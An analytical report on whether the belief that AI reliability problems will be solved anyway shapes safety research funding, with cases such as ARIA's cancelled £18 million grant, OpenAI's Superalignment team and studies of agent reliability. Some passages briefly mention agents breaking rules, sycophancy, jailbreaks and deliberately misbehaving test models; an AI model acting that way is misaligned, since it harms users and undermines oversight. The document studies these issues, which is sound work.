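New government money explains much of the growth in evaluations. Governments supplied $76 million of the $96.7 million in the history dataset, mainly through new institutes in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. Ministers who set up a public testing body may be responding to voters, to a summit or to what other countries are doing. Their spending changes every research direction's share of the total, even if no philanthropist has changed their mind about scaling. For example, if a foundation keeps giving $10 million a year to oversight research while total funding grows from $20 million to $100 million, its grant falls from half of the total to a tenth.

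The collapse of the FTX Future Fund might explain some of the decline after 2022. The fund had paid out $18.7 million, less than a tenth of the itemized grants for 2022 and 2023, but researchers had been planning around a much larger pledge. Other funders then faced more applicants with less money available in total, and may have become choosier for that reason alone. This explanation fits the fall in Open Philanthropy's grants in 2023 better than the steeper fall in 2024, more than a year after the collapse. It also doesn't explain why evaluations did well while other technical work shrank.

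Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are easy to confuse with the belief that problems will be solved by default, since rapid progress encourages both. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants cites shorter timelines as a reason to give more and decide faster, and also expects new donors to enter the field. The organization's giving rose sharply as its confidence in AI progress grew. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* presents a similar argument from Resolution, the recipient: AI systems are now good enough to help with theoretical alignment research, so it is time to fund a lot of it. Using enthusiasm about AI as a proxy for p, the chance that a problem will be solved anyway, would therefore get the direction of the relationship between p and funding wrong.

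Shorter timelines could still change which research gets funded. If powerful AI may arrive in three years, a proof technique that needs ten years to mature is much less attractive to fund, even if no one else is likely to develop it. A funder could therefore cut spending on verification by proof without changing its estimate of p.

A shortage of applicants is a less convincing explanation now than it may once have been. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the Alignment Project, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. The grantmaking.ai round, which distributed $1 million in small grants in 2026, had 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 projects received money. Many rejected applications may have been weak. Coefficient Giving said it could spend substantially more than the $40 million planned for its 2025 call if the quality was high enough.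 It still thinks the field has more promising projects than people to do them.

Grantmakers may be scarcer than applicants. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the field lacks the capacity to distribute the money it is about to receive. Coefficient Giving also describes staff time as its main constraint. Open Philanthropy at one point had only one person whose main job was funding technical research projects, and they began making grants in November 2022. With so few staff, one person's interests or change of job could affect how funding is divided among research areas for a whole year. Staff who are short of time may also prefer one call for benchmark proposals, which are easy to compare, to a dozen unusual projects on oversight.

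A change in how research is labelled can look like a change in funding priorities. In 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart replaced "safety" in its name with "standards and innovation". If a database stops counting reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety because it is now a routine part of building commercial models, it will show less safety research even if more people are working on it. Labels can also hide work that fits the hypothesis. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announces $412,500 to make AI agents safer and more reliable. A compiler could reasonably file the grant under robustness, alignment or agents, but a test of robustness funding would count it only if it were filed under robustness.

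### A design that could isolate belief

More detailed totals wouldn't separate these explanations, because new governments, shorter timelines and optimism about scale all arrived within a few years of one another. Comparing different evaluators' views of the same application would do better. SFF used twelve part-time recommenders in its 2026 main round, and Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform with a similar process, has confirmed fifteen evaluators. Each evaluator could record two probabilities before scoring an application: p, and the chance that this team will succeed. Researchers could then estimate

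score = application effect + evaluator effect + β × p + γ × chance of success + error

The application effect covers everything about a proposal that all its evaluators see, such as the budget and the team's record. The evaluator effect accounts for some people scoring every proposal high or low. β is the number of points by which a score changes as p goes from 0 to 1. Suppose two evaluators agree about a team's chance of success, but one puts p at 0.2 and gives 8 points, while the other puts it at 0.8 and gives 5. If the first evaluator usually scores a point higher than the second, the remaining difference is 2 points for a 0.6 difference in p, which makes β about −3.3. One pair is too few for a reliable estimate, but several hundred could give a usable one.

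Evaluators would need to receive applications at random, so that verification specialists don't assess most of the verification proposals. Even then, a specialist who receives one may like it for reasons unrelated to p.

An experiment timed to a new model release could address that. All evaluators would record their forecasts and scores, a randomly chosen half would be briefed on how often the new model makes errors, and then everyone would repeat both. If the briefed group raised its p for hallucination projects and lowered their scores by a point more than the other group did, the briefing would have caused the difference. Scores for projects on an unrelated problem, such as protecting model files from theft, would show whether the briefing had made evaluators harsher about everything. The second group could get the same briefing before final decisions, so that no applicant lost funding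 because of the experiment.

This would measure how belief affects the way a budget is divided among projects, but not the budget's size, which donors usually set themselves. Tallinn financed $34.1 million of SFF's 2026 main round, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, financed $29.0 million. Explaining the budget's size would also require the donors' forecasts, recorded before they chose the amounts.

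## Funding decisions whose reasons are on record

ARIA is one of the few funders that have publicly explained why they cancelled a grant competition. To judge how much such an explanation reveals, it helps to know whether the decision-makers stated their belief that AI reliability problems would be solved anyway beforehand, when it couldn't yet serve as an excuse, and whether they would have decided differently without it. It also helps to know which way the money moved and whether the belief has turned out to be right.

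### ARIA and the £18 million

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with a plan for "gatekeepers", AI systems that would let another AI agent act only within agreed limits. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) lists balancing an electricity grid as one possible use. Experts would need a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what counts as unsafe, such as a blackout. The gatekeeper would require a proof that the agent's chance of causing a blackout stays below a set limit. One part of the programme would build tools for writing the models and checking the proofs, another would train AI to use the tools, and a third would try the results in industry.

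Dalrymple also wanted to change what people believed was solvable. Dalrymple estimated that people thought AI with mathematical guarantees would need 30 more years of research and earn about 3 percent of the profits of unrestricted AI. A successful programme would shift those perceptions to 13 years and 6 percent. In a simplified game-theory model, rival developers would then have reason to build only AI with such guarantees as long as the others did.

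In April 2025, ARIA advertised the job of training the AI. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months on detailed plans. One nonprofit organisation would then receive £18 million, or 31 percent of the programme's budget, to train AI to build models of the world, reason from them consistently, verify that a plan was safe, and control a system within the safety limits. Applicants for the large grant had until 1 October and needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

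In the call, ARIA warned that it might fund nobody if it wasn't confident enough in any team. It also asked applicants to predict how much their measures of success would improve over two years, from both their own work and general progress in AI. To answer honestly, applicants would have to estimate how much of that improvement would have happened without the grant.

ARIA announced in November 2025 that it had stopped the selection. In the interview that ARIA published, Dalrymple says every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and measurements by the nonprofit METR had also exceeded expectations. Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose no winner, because a dedicated team had become much less valuable now that many of the capabilities would "come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately,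 an option that hadn't occurred to Dalrymple so close to the deadline. They called the chief executive, who agreed.

Nora Ammann, who later replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote the revised thesis of May 2026. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA kept the £18 million in the programme and moved it to the tools for modelling and verification. These include a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance, and a database that can reject theorems submitted without a valid proof. ARIA is also funding ways to help people inspect the stated requirements. If machines write and check the proofs, a mistake in the requirements is one of the main ways an unsafe system could get through.

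The same forecast therefore made one project less valuable and another more valuable, as it should when AI and the tools for checking it are complements. Dalrymple expected AI and the tools to benefit each other. AI companies want difficult new tasks for training their models, and ARIA would publish its tools for them to use. A model trained to prove things with those tools would then make the tools more useful to everyone else. Proofs also make good training tasks because a model can't pass by handling only the cases in a test.

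Ammann gives a second reason for the new plan. ARIA had hoped that governments and companies would agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, but timely agreement had become less likely. Ammann links this to the programme's new aim of making society more resilient to AI, starting with computer security, and links the £18 million specifically to the speed of AI progress. The two reasons are hard to separate in practice, since a funder that still expected a worldwide gatekeeper system might have wanted its own team to build one.

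ARIA later also cancelled a planned call for applications of AI in physical systems, though projects already under way in this area continued. In an update on the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that the original plan had relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which progress had proved wrong. A safer way to deploy AI gives less protection when anyone can obtain an unsafe version, while software that resists attack becomes more valuable. ARIA now lists the machine-learning work as cancelled and invites teams to build security software whose most important properties have machine-checked proofs. A separate team will attack each system.

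How much spending on verification rose depends on what counts as verification. The tools gained £18 million, but one of the cancelled team's four jobs was to train AI to do verification. If the team had divided its budget equally, it would have spent £4.5 million on that job, making the net rise £13.5 million. Arguably, all four jobs were verification research, because together they were supposed to produce systems with guarantees. On that definition, total spending didn't change, and ARIA only switched from training AI providers to building what they would need.

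ARIA's account is still the clearest example of a funding decision changed by the belief that AI reliability problems will be solved anyway. Dalrymple describes the belief as decisive. However, apart from hints in the call for proposals, ARIA published this reasoning only when it announced the decision. It also hasn't published the applications, so outsiders can't tell whether a stronger set of teams would have changed Dalrymple's mind.

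The forecast looks right about AI writing code and proofs. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs without help, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Ammann's reading list also includes a *Nature* paper from November 2025 on AI that produces formal proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Companies developed these abilities without ARIA's £18 million. It is less clear whether AI can now build trustworthy models of a supply chain or a power grid, which the cancelled team would also have worked on. Such models matter because a proof about a grid is of little use if the model leaves out how transformers behave in a heatwave.

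### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far on the problem over four years, and set the same four years as the deadline for solving the main technical challenges.

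The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and run it on a huge scale. To train it, they would use other AI systems to help people judge work that is hard to evaluate. They would then search the trained system for bad behaviour and signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some models to misbehave and check whether their methods could detect the misbehaviour.

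OpenAI said it was "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem", which is different from expecting the problem to be solved anyway. Three weeks later, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike gave an 85 percent chance that some version of the plan would succeed, up from about 60 percent a year earlier. A play-money prediction market put the chance of success within four years, a harder target, at 15 percent. Leike's 85 percent can't be used as p, the chance that somebody else solves the problem in time anyway, because it includes the efforts of the team that was asking for the resources.

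Leike became more optimistic after seeing how well training on human ratings had worked. Leike had once thought the method might fail altogether, but people preferred a small model trained this way to a model 100 times larger without the training. Leike didn't expect the method to work on AI much smarter than people, because people wouldn't understand what they were rating. Still, the first serious attempt at alignment had gone better than expected, which suggested to Leike that the problem was easier than it had seemed.

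The Superalignment plan also relied on a forecast of what others would do anyway. It needed a model clever enough to do research, but Leike wasn't working on building one because he thought that would "definitely happen" through the efforts of many other people. He also expected the wider field to automate the routine work of designing and running experiments, so the Superalignment team could concentrate on making the model trustworthy and on questions such as which experiments were worth running. ARIA later made a similar choice when it left AI capabilities to the companies and spent its money on tools.

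Leike's expectation that AI could do alignment research was a reason to ask for more computing power, because more compute would then produce more research. Leike described turning compute into alignment as one of the team's main bets. Leike said a 20 percent share of compute was large enough to show that OpenAI was serious. A much larger share would have raised doubts about whether the company could keep its promise and still train leading models.

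OpenAI had meanwhile moved the alignment of its current models to other teams. Before ChatGPT, half of its alignment group had worked on the company's best existing models and half on problems that didn't exist yet. ChatGPT's success made the practical work part of a major product, and Leike estimated that more than a hundred people across the company were now doing it. So OpenAI assigned problems that customers already had to people with commercial reasons to fix them, and created a separate team for the rest. Leike didn't think the practical problems were solved, and he listed hallucinations and jailbreaks among the subjects that other research groups could usefully study.

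The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. The team had an ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more computing power between reviews.

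It is hard to say how far OpenAI fell short, because nobody defined the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team would have been due about 17 units after ten months on the first reading, 4 on the second and perhaps 1 on the third. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet", but it had promised the compute for work on the problem, not only for this team. Still, the refusals suggest that the team wanted computing power it could have used immediately, and Kahn's sources on the team said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

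Kahn's sources and the people involved give several explanations:

- Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.
- Five sources said the shortage became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share.
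- Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would make the boardroom dispute at most part of the cause.
- Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn interprets this as a move towards testing models in development and away from theories about controlling future ones.

None of them blames a belief that the problem would be solved anyway. Altman and Brockman come closest, since people who think careful testing of each new model will be enough have less reason to pay for a team that works on models that are still far off. But they said that OpenAI had to keep increasing its safety work to match the stakes of each model, and didn't say that testing would be enough. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI didn't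 answer Kahn's questions.

When OpenAI created the team, it stated its belief about solvability in advance, and that belief supported a large promise of resources. There is no evidence that such a belief affected the decision to close the team. Leike's deadline for a solution is mid-2027, so it hasn't passed yet, although the team that made the forecast no longer exists. Part of the forecast has held up so far. Leike told Filan that GPT-4 wasn't clever enough to be much use for alignment research, but by 2026 he was reporting that Claude models wrote almost all of the research code for his new team at Anthropic.

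### Two cases of pessimism

Doubts about whether a problem can be solved at all have a longer record in AI funding. In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who didn't work on AI, to assess the field. His 1973 report divided AI research into three groups. He saw value in two of them, automation for practical purposes such as reading printed characters and the use of computers to study the brain. He was scathing about the third, which was supposed to connect the other two and included building general-purpose robots, because its results had fallen far short of its promises.

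Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider. With 30 possible moves at each turn, a chess game can go 900 ways over two turns and 729 million ways over six. Programs that could handle a few toy blocks on a table might therefore be useless in an ordinary kitchen. AI researchers replied that good rules of thumb could cut the search down. Lighthill thought such rules had to come from human knowledge of each subject, so they would not lead to a general method.

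British public funding for AI shrank in the following years, though research continued at a few universities, including Edinburgh. Lighthill had stated the pessimistic belief before the cuts, so this case passes a test that ARIA's passes only in part. It is less certain that the belief was decisive. The historian Jon Agar found that the research council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, though the report was supposed to be independent. Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. The council may therefore have commissioned a verdict it was already inclined to accept, from someone who judged research partly by its usefulness and not only by its chance of success.

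Lighthill was right that the methods of 1973 would not produce a general-purpose robot. But the combinatorial explosion wasn't a permanent obstacle, because programs later learned their own rules of thumb from data. Britain resumed large-scale AI funding in 1983 through the Alvey programme for advanced computing. The government was reacting more to an ambitious Japanese computing project than to any rebuttal of Lighthill's argument.

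The dispute over perceptrons concerned a different kind of AI, simple neural networks that learned by adjusting the weight they gave to each input. Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured programs that manipulate symbols according to rules, analysed its limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

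A simple example shows what kind of limit they had in mind. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights a and b, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold t. The correct answers require

0 ≤ t,  a > t,  b > t,  a + b ≤ t

The two middle conditions mean that a + b is greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b must be greater than t. That contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can satisfy all the conditions.

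A network with another layer between input and output can solve this problem easily. In 1969 there was no widely accepted way to train such networks, and Minsky and Papert guessed that studying them would lead nowhere. Their mathematics didn't prove this guess, but people came to treat their book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. The field revived after researchers popularised an effective training method in 1986. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers.

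Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the participants for a 1996 study in the journal *Social Studies of Science*, in which he questions the usual story that Minsky and Papert's book killed neural network research. Several groups had already given up neural networks before it appeared. Meanwhile, symbolic AI was becoming established at a few American universities, with generous support from the US defence research agency. Olazaran argues that the success of these institutions helps to explain why people accepted the broad interpretation of Minsky and Papert's results. So past funding can shape beliefs about whether a problem is solvable, and those beliefs can then influence later funding.

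Papert wrote in 1988 that he and Minsky had been driven to write *Perceptrons* partly by seeing funding and effort go to misguided attempts to apply neural networks. They had a belief about what was solvable and wanted it to affect funding. Olazaran's chronology makes it doubtful that the book was decisive, because much of the decline in neural network research came before it.

Both cases show that funders respond to beliefs about solvability, but neither shows them abandoning a problem because they expected somebody else to solve it. A grant looks worthless to a funder who thinks the problem is hopeless whoever funds it, and also to one who thinks the problem will almost certainly be solved without the grant. But new evidence of rapid progress should make the first funder more willing to fund the research and the second less willing.

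### How software became reliable without proof

Program verification comes closer to the present question, because many computer scientists once thought that software couldn't become reliable without it. In 1969, Tony Hoare published a way to reason about programs using statements of the form {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For example,

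{x = 4}  x := x + 1  {x = 5}

is correct, because adding 1 to 4 gives 5. A proof about a longer program joins many such steps, so that the final statement of one becomes the starting assumption of the next. Testing seemed inadequate by comparison. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need nearly 600 years.

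Programs grew enormously over the following decades, and almost none were proved correct, but they didn't fail as badly as Hoare had feared. He asked why in his 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* He cited Donald MacKenzie's research on deaths involving computers, which found that software errors had caused only a small share of them.

Hoare's answer was that software companies had adopted the habits of other engineers. They managed design strictly, had colleagues review each other's work, and ran large collections of tests aimed at the places where errors were most likely. When customers found a fault, the company fixed it in the next version, so a widely used product slowly lost its most troublesome errors. Programmers also built in more protection than they expected to need. A payroll program might check that every salary is positive even though an earlier program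 already has, just as a bridge is built to carry more than its expected load.

This is the best historical example of the market version of the solved-by-default belief coming true. A funder who refused a verification grant in 1975, expecting ordinary engineering to make office software good enough, would have been right. But the improvement came from companies paying large numbers of people to review and test software, not simply from faster computers. Hoare also gave formal research some of the credit, because it had supplied concepts that good programmers used even when they weren't proving programs correct. One such concept is the assertion, a statement about what must be true at some point in a program. Hoare's method uses assertions in proofs, while programmers often use them as automatic checks during testing.

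Ordinary engineering also didn't work equally well everywhere. In 1994, a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to certain division problems because a few entries were missing from a table inside the chip. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. Customers demanded replacements anyway, and the company set aside $475 million. Intel couldn't correct chips already inside computers by sending out a new version, which was one of the methods on Hoare's list. Chip makers then used formal proof much more for arithmetic.

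Security was another exception. An error that affects one input in a billion hardly matters when users mean no harm, but an attacker will look for that input and use it every time. Customers also don't complain about errors they never notice, so those errors miss the cycle of complaints and corrections that had improved office software. This helps explain why military and intelligence agencies were among the most important funders of program verification in the United States, while most commercial firms showed little interest.

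Their patience was rewarded after about 40 years. In 2009, a team in Australia announced a proof that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, behaves exactly as specified. A kernel is the central program that controls what all the others may do. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C code and took roughly 20 person-years, including the development of new methods, or around 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, a system of 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, and Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with a system's size.

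The US defence research agency, DARPA, built on seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012 and was first led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive. Researchers put verified components into a small drone and a Boeing helicopter that could fly with or without a pilot. Professional hackers then spent six weeks trying to take over the helicopter, starting with access to one part of its computer system, but couldn't reach the flight controls. The researchers had proved correct only the components that kept an intruder in one part of the system from reaching the rest.

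Fisher and two colleagues later explained why verification had become practical. Processors were faster, which would have happened without any verification research. They also credited better automation of proofs, specialised kinds of logic, a stock of existing proofs and tools, and the decision to write programs and proofs together instead of trying to verify finished software. Most of these depended on years of dedicated research. A funder who waited for general progress in computing would have had the fast processors in 2009 but few of the methods and tools needed for verification.

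No decision to cut verification funding comes with a published statement that ordinary engineering would make verification unnecessary. The history is therefore better evidence about whether that belief can be right than about whether it affects funding. The belief was right for most commercial software but wrong for systems under attack, and it would have been a serious mistake for every funder to act on it. ARIA is now betting that AI can remove the cost that kept proof out of ordinary software. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple cited HACMS as evidence that verified software can be secure and suggested that AI might make verification faster and cheaper.

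### The same questions for each case

| Case | Belief | Stated beforehand? | Decisive? | Where the money went | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, 2025 | Companies will soon develop the needed AI capabilities anyway | Hinted at in the call, stated with the announcement | Yes, according to the director | £18 million from training AI to verification tools | Yes for code and proofs, unclear for models of the world |
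| OpenAI creates its team, 2023 | A concerted effort with AI's help can solve alignment | Yes | It was a major reason | To alignment, though much of the promised computing power never came | Unsettled until at least 2027 |
| OpenAI closes its team, 2024 | None that any source mentions | No | No evidence | Away from a separate team for future AI | Doesn't apply |
| Lighthill report, 1973 | General-purpose AI is out of reach | Yes | Uncertain, as the council had already given a steer | Away from British AI research | Yes for the methods of the time, no in the long run |
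| Perceptrons, 1960s | Neural networks are a dead end | In part, though many researchers had left before the book | Doubtful | Towards symbolic AI | Yes for a single layer, no for several |
| Program verification, 1969–2017 | Software needs proof to be reliable | Yes, as a reason to do the research | No single decision on record | Mostly from security agencies to verification | No for most software, yes for some chips and for systems under attack |

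ARIA's is the only decision in the table in which a funder withdrew money because it expected somebody else to do the work. ARIA moved the £18 million from research on AI capabilities to research on checking them. The hypothesis that believing reliability problems will be solved anyway draws funding away from reliability research predicts the opposite. One decision can't refute that hypothesis, particularly since ARIA had set up the programme to pursue mathematical guarantees and was unlikely to spend the money on something else entirely. A general science funder with the same forecast might have moved the money to cancer research.

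The lack of a clear case on the other side is also weak evidence, because funders seldom publish their reasons for rejecting applications. A public explanation could embarrass the applicant or start an argument, and it takes time that small staffs don't have. More than 500 applications were rejected in the 2026 grantmaking.ai round. Suppose funders reject 1,000 applications for AI safety research, 50 of them because the funders believe reliability problems will be solved anyway. If each rejection has a 1 in 200 chance of being made public with its reasons, there is about a 78 percent chance that none of the 50 ever will be.

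Funders' published reasons are also a biased sample of the reasons behind their decisions. ARIA could present its cancellation as a step towards a more ambitious plan. OpenAI explained at length why it was starting a team but said much less about why it closed the team. A foundation that stopped funding hallucination research because it thought the next model would probably fix the problem would have no reason to announce its decision.

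Funders could publish their reasons for refusing applications without naming anyone. For each refusal, reviewers could record one main reason from a short list that includes "likely to be solved without this grant" and "unlikely to succeed", and the funder could publish yearly totals for each area of research. If verification proposals were refused for the first reason far more often than other proposals of similar quality, that would be direct evidence that the belief that these problems will be solved anyway was reducing funding for verification research.

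## Measurements of whether larger and newer models are more reliable

A funder might turn down a verification project because they expect the next model to fix the problem. Tests of existing models can show how plausible that expectation is. But a new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in training and tools as well as size, and companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to separate the effects of these changes. Comparing releases can therefore show whether reliability has improved without showing whether scale was the cause. Measuring the effect of scale requires comparing models that differ in little besides size.

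### Fifteen models and five attempts at every task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers, looks up bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. One extra success on these tasks raises a model's τ-bench accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

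The agents attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data, and after each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They turned the results into twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metrics | What they cover | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, steps and cost | Little improvement |
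| Robustness | 3 | Whether performance survives failed tools, new formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope with failed tools and new formats, but rewording still causes errors |
| Predictability | 3 | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Better calibration, but mixed results on spotting which tasks will fail |
| Safety | 2 | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that could do | Far fewer violations |

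Overall reliability, the average of the first three groups, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas a GAIA agent that misreads a question may run a completely different web search. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99 times and then deletes a database would still score highly.

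The researchers suspect, but can't confirm, that companies deliberately trained their models to be better calibrated and to break fewer rules. If so, the biggest improvements came in the areas that companies worked on, which supports the market version of the solved-by-default belief more than the scale version. But every agent was still badly overconfident on τ-bench, where only the newer Claude models had improved somewhat. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

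Users also can't tell from good calibration alone which answers to check. An agent that solves 70 of 100 tasks and reports 70 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its users still don't know which 30 tasks failed. On GAIA, newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate but no better at identifying their own failures, and some of the most recent were worse at it. A company using an agent that can't identify its failures would have to check every answer or accept the errors.

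Rabanser and colleagues also compared larger and smaller models. The larger ones were generally better calibrated, more robust and less likely to break rules, but the smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The researchers think larger models vary more from one attempt to the next because they have more ways to solve a task. The way the researchers measure consistency may also help explain the result.

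### What the consistency score measures

The main consistency metric looks at whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, and the sum is over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose an agent solves each task in four attempts out of five. Each task contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)², so the agent scores 0.36. Another agent that always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, although both agents have an accuracy of 80 percent.

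An agent that never solves any task also gets a consistency score of 1, so small models may look consistent partly because they keep failing the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues give this explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks. If the success rate on a task rises from 10 percent to 50 percent and then to 90 percent over three generations of models, the task's consistency score goes from 0.64 to 0 and back to 0.64. An average score that stays flat over two years could therefore hide progress, because models may start to solve some tasks occasionally while becoming fully reliable on others.

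The test may also have been slightly unfair to newer models. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words wherever they could. Users can't turn it off in models that reason at length before answering, most of which are recent, so those models ran on their usual settings. Some of their inconsistency may come from those settings.

Inconsistency can even be useful to someone with a good way of checking results. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of solving any task and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99.97 percent of the time, and a reliable checker could pick out the successful one. An agent that always fails the same 20 percent of tasks would gain nothing from extra attempts. Without a checker, though, the inconsistent agent gets through five attempts without an error only 33 percent of the time. In one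 of its data-analysis tests, Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, gives an agent credit for a task only if all five of its runs succeed (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

### Would enough capability make an agent reliable?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim to be certain every time. But they reply that today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tests, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as agents improve. Until a model is close to perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

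Under the consistency formula, high enough accuracy guarantees high consistency. An agent with accuracy a scores at least (2a − 1)², because the average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. At 80 percent accuracy the minimum is 0.36, so the agent in the example above was as inconsistent as an agent with its accuracy can be. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 percent.

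The objection is right about a job that stays the same, such as applying an airline's refund rules, even if researchers write harder benchmarks. An agent that handles 99 percent of refunds correctly must also be highly consistent, so a funder who cares only about that job could reasonably wait for better models. But companies give more capable agents longer and harder work, where accuracy starts low again. They also use these agents more, so the number of mistakes can rise even when the error rate falls. An agent that is highly accurate with one set of instructions may also become less accurate when those instructions are reworded.

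Rabanser and colleagues list the role of scale as an open question. They say their results suggest that scaling alone isn't enough, but that settling the question would take studies that control for model size, training data and the software around the agent.

### Which safety tests improve with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general way to identify which safety problems bigger models might fix. The researchers gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's results into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test results that varies most between models. The score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the models' test results.

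They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so ρ = 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent. ρ is 100 percent when the two rankings are identical and −100 percent when one is the exact reverse of the other.

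For comparison, tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The safety tests ranged very widely, with higher scores always meaning safer behaviour:

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ANLI | Correct conclusions from deliberately tricky sentences | 81.5% |
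| TruthfulQA | Few common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Little discrimination between groups of people | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Harmful requests refused despite attempts to trick the model | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Answers that don't just repeat what the user wants to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Little knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

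About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined largely measured general ability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety, and they suggest that some researchers do this to appeal to grantmakers.

They also advise the field to "deemphasize issues likely to be resolved through model scaling" and work on problems that will persist or get worse. This advice bases research priorities on the belief that some problems will be solved anyway, and they support that belief with a measurement. By their figures, stopping models from repeating common misconceptions would be a poor choice of project, and work on jailbreaks would be a better one.

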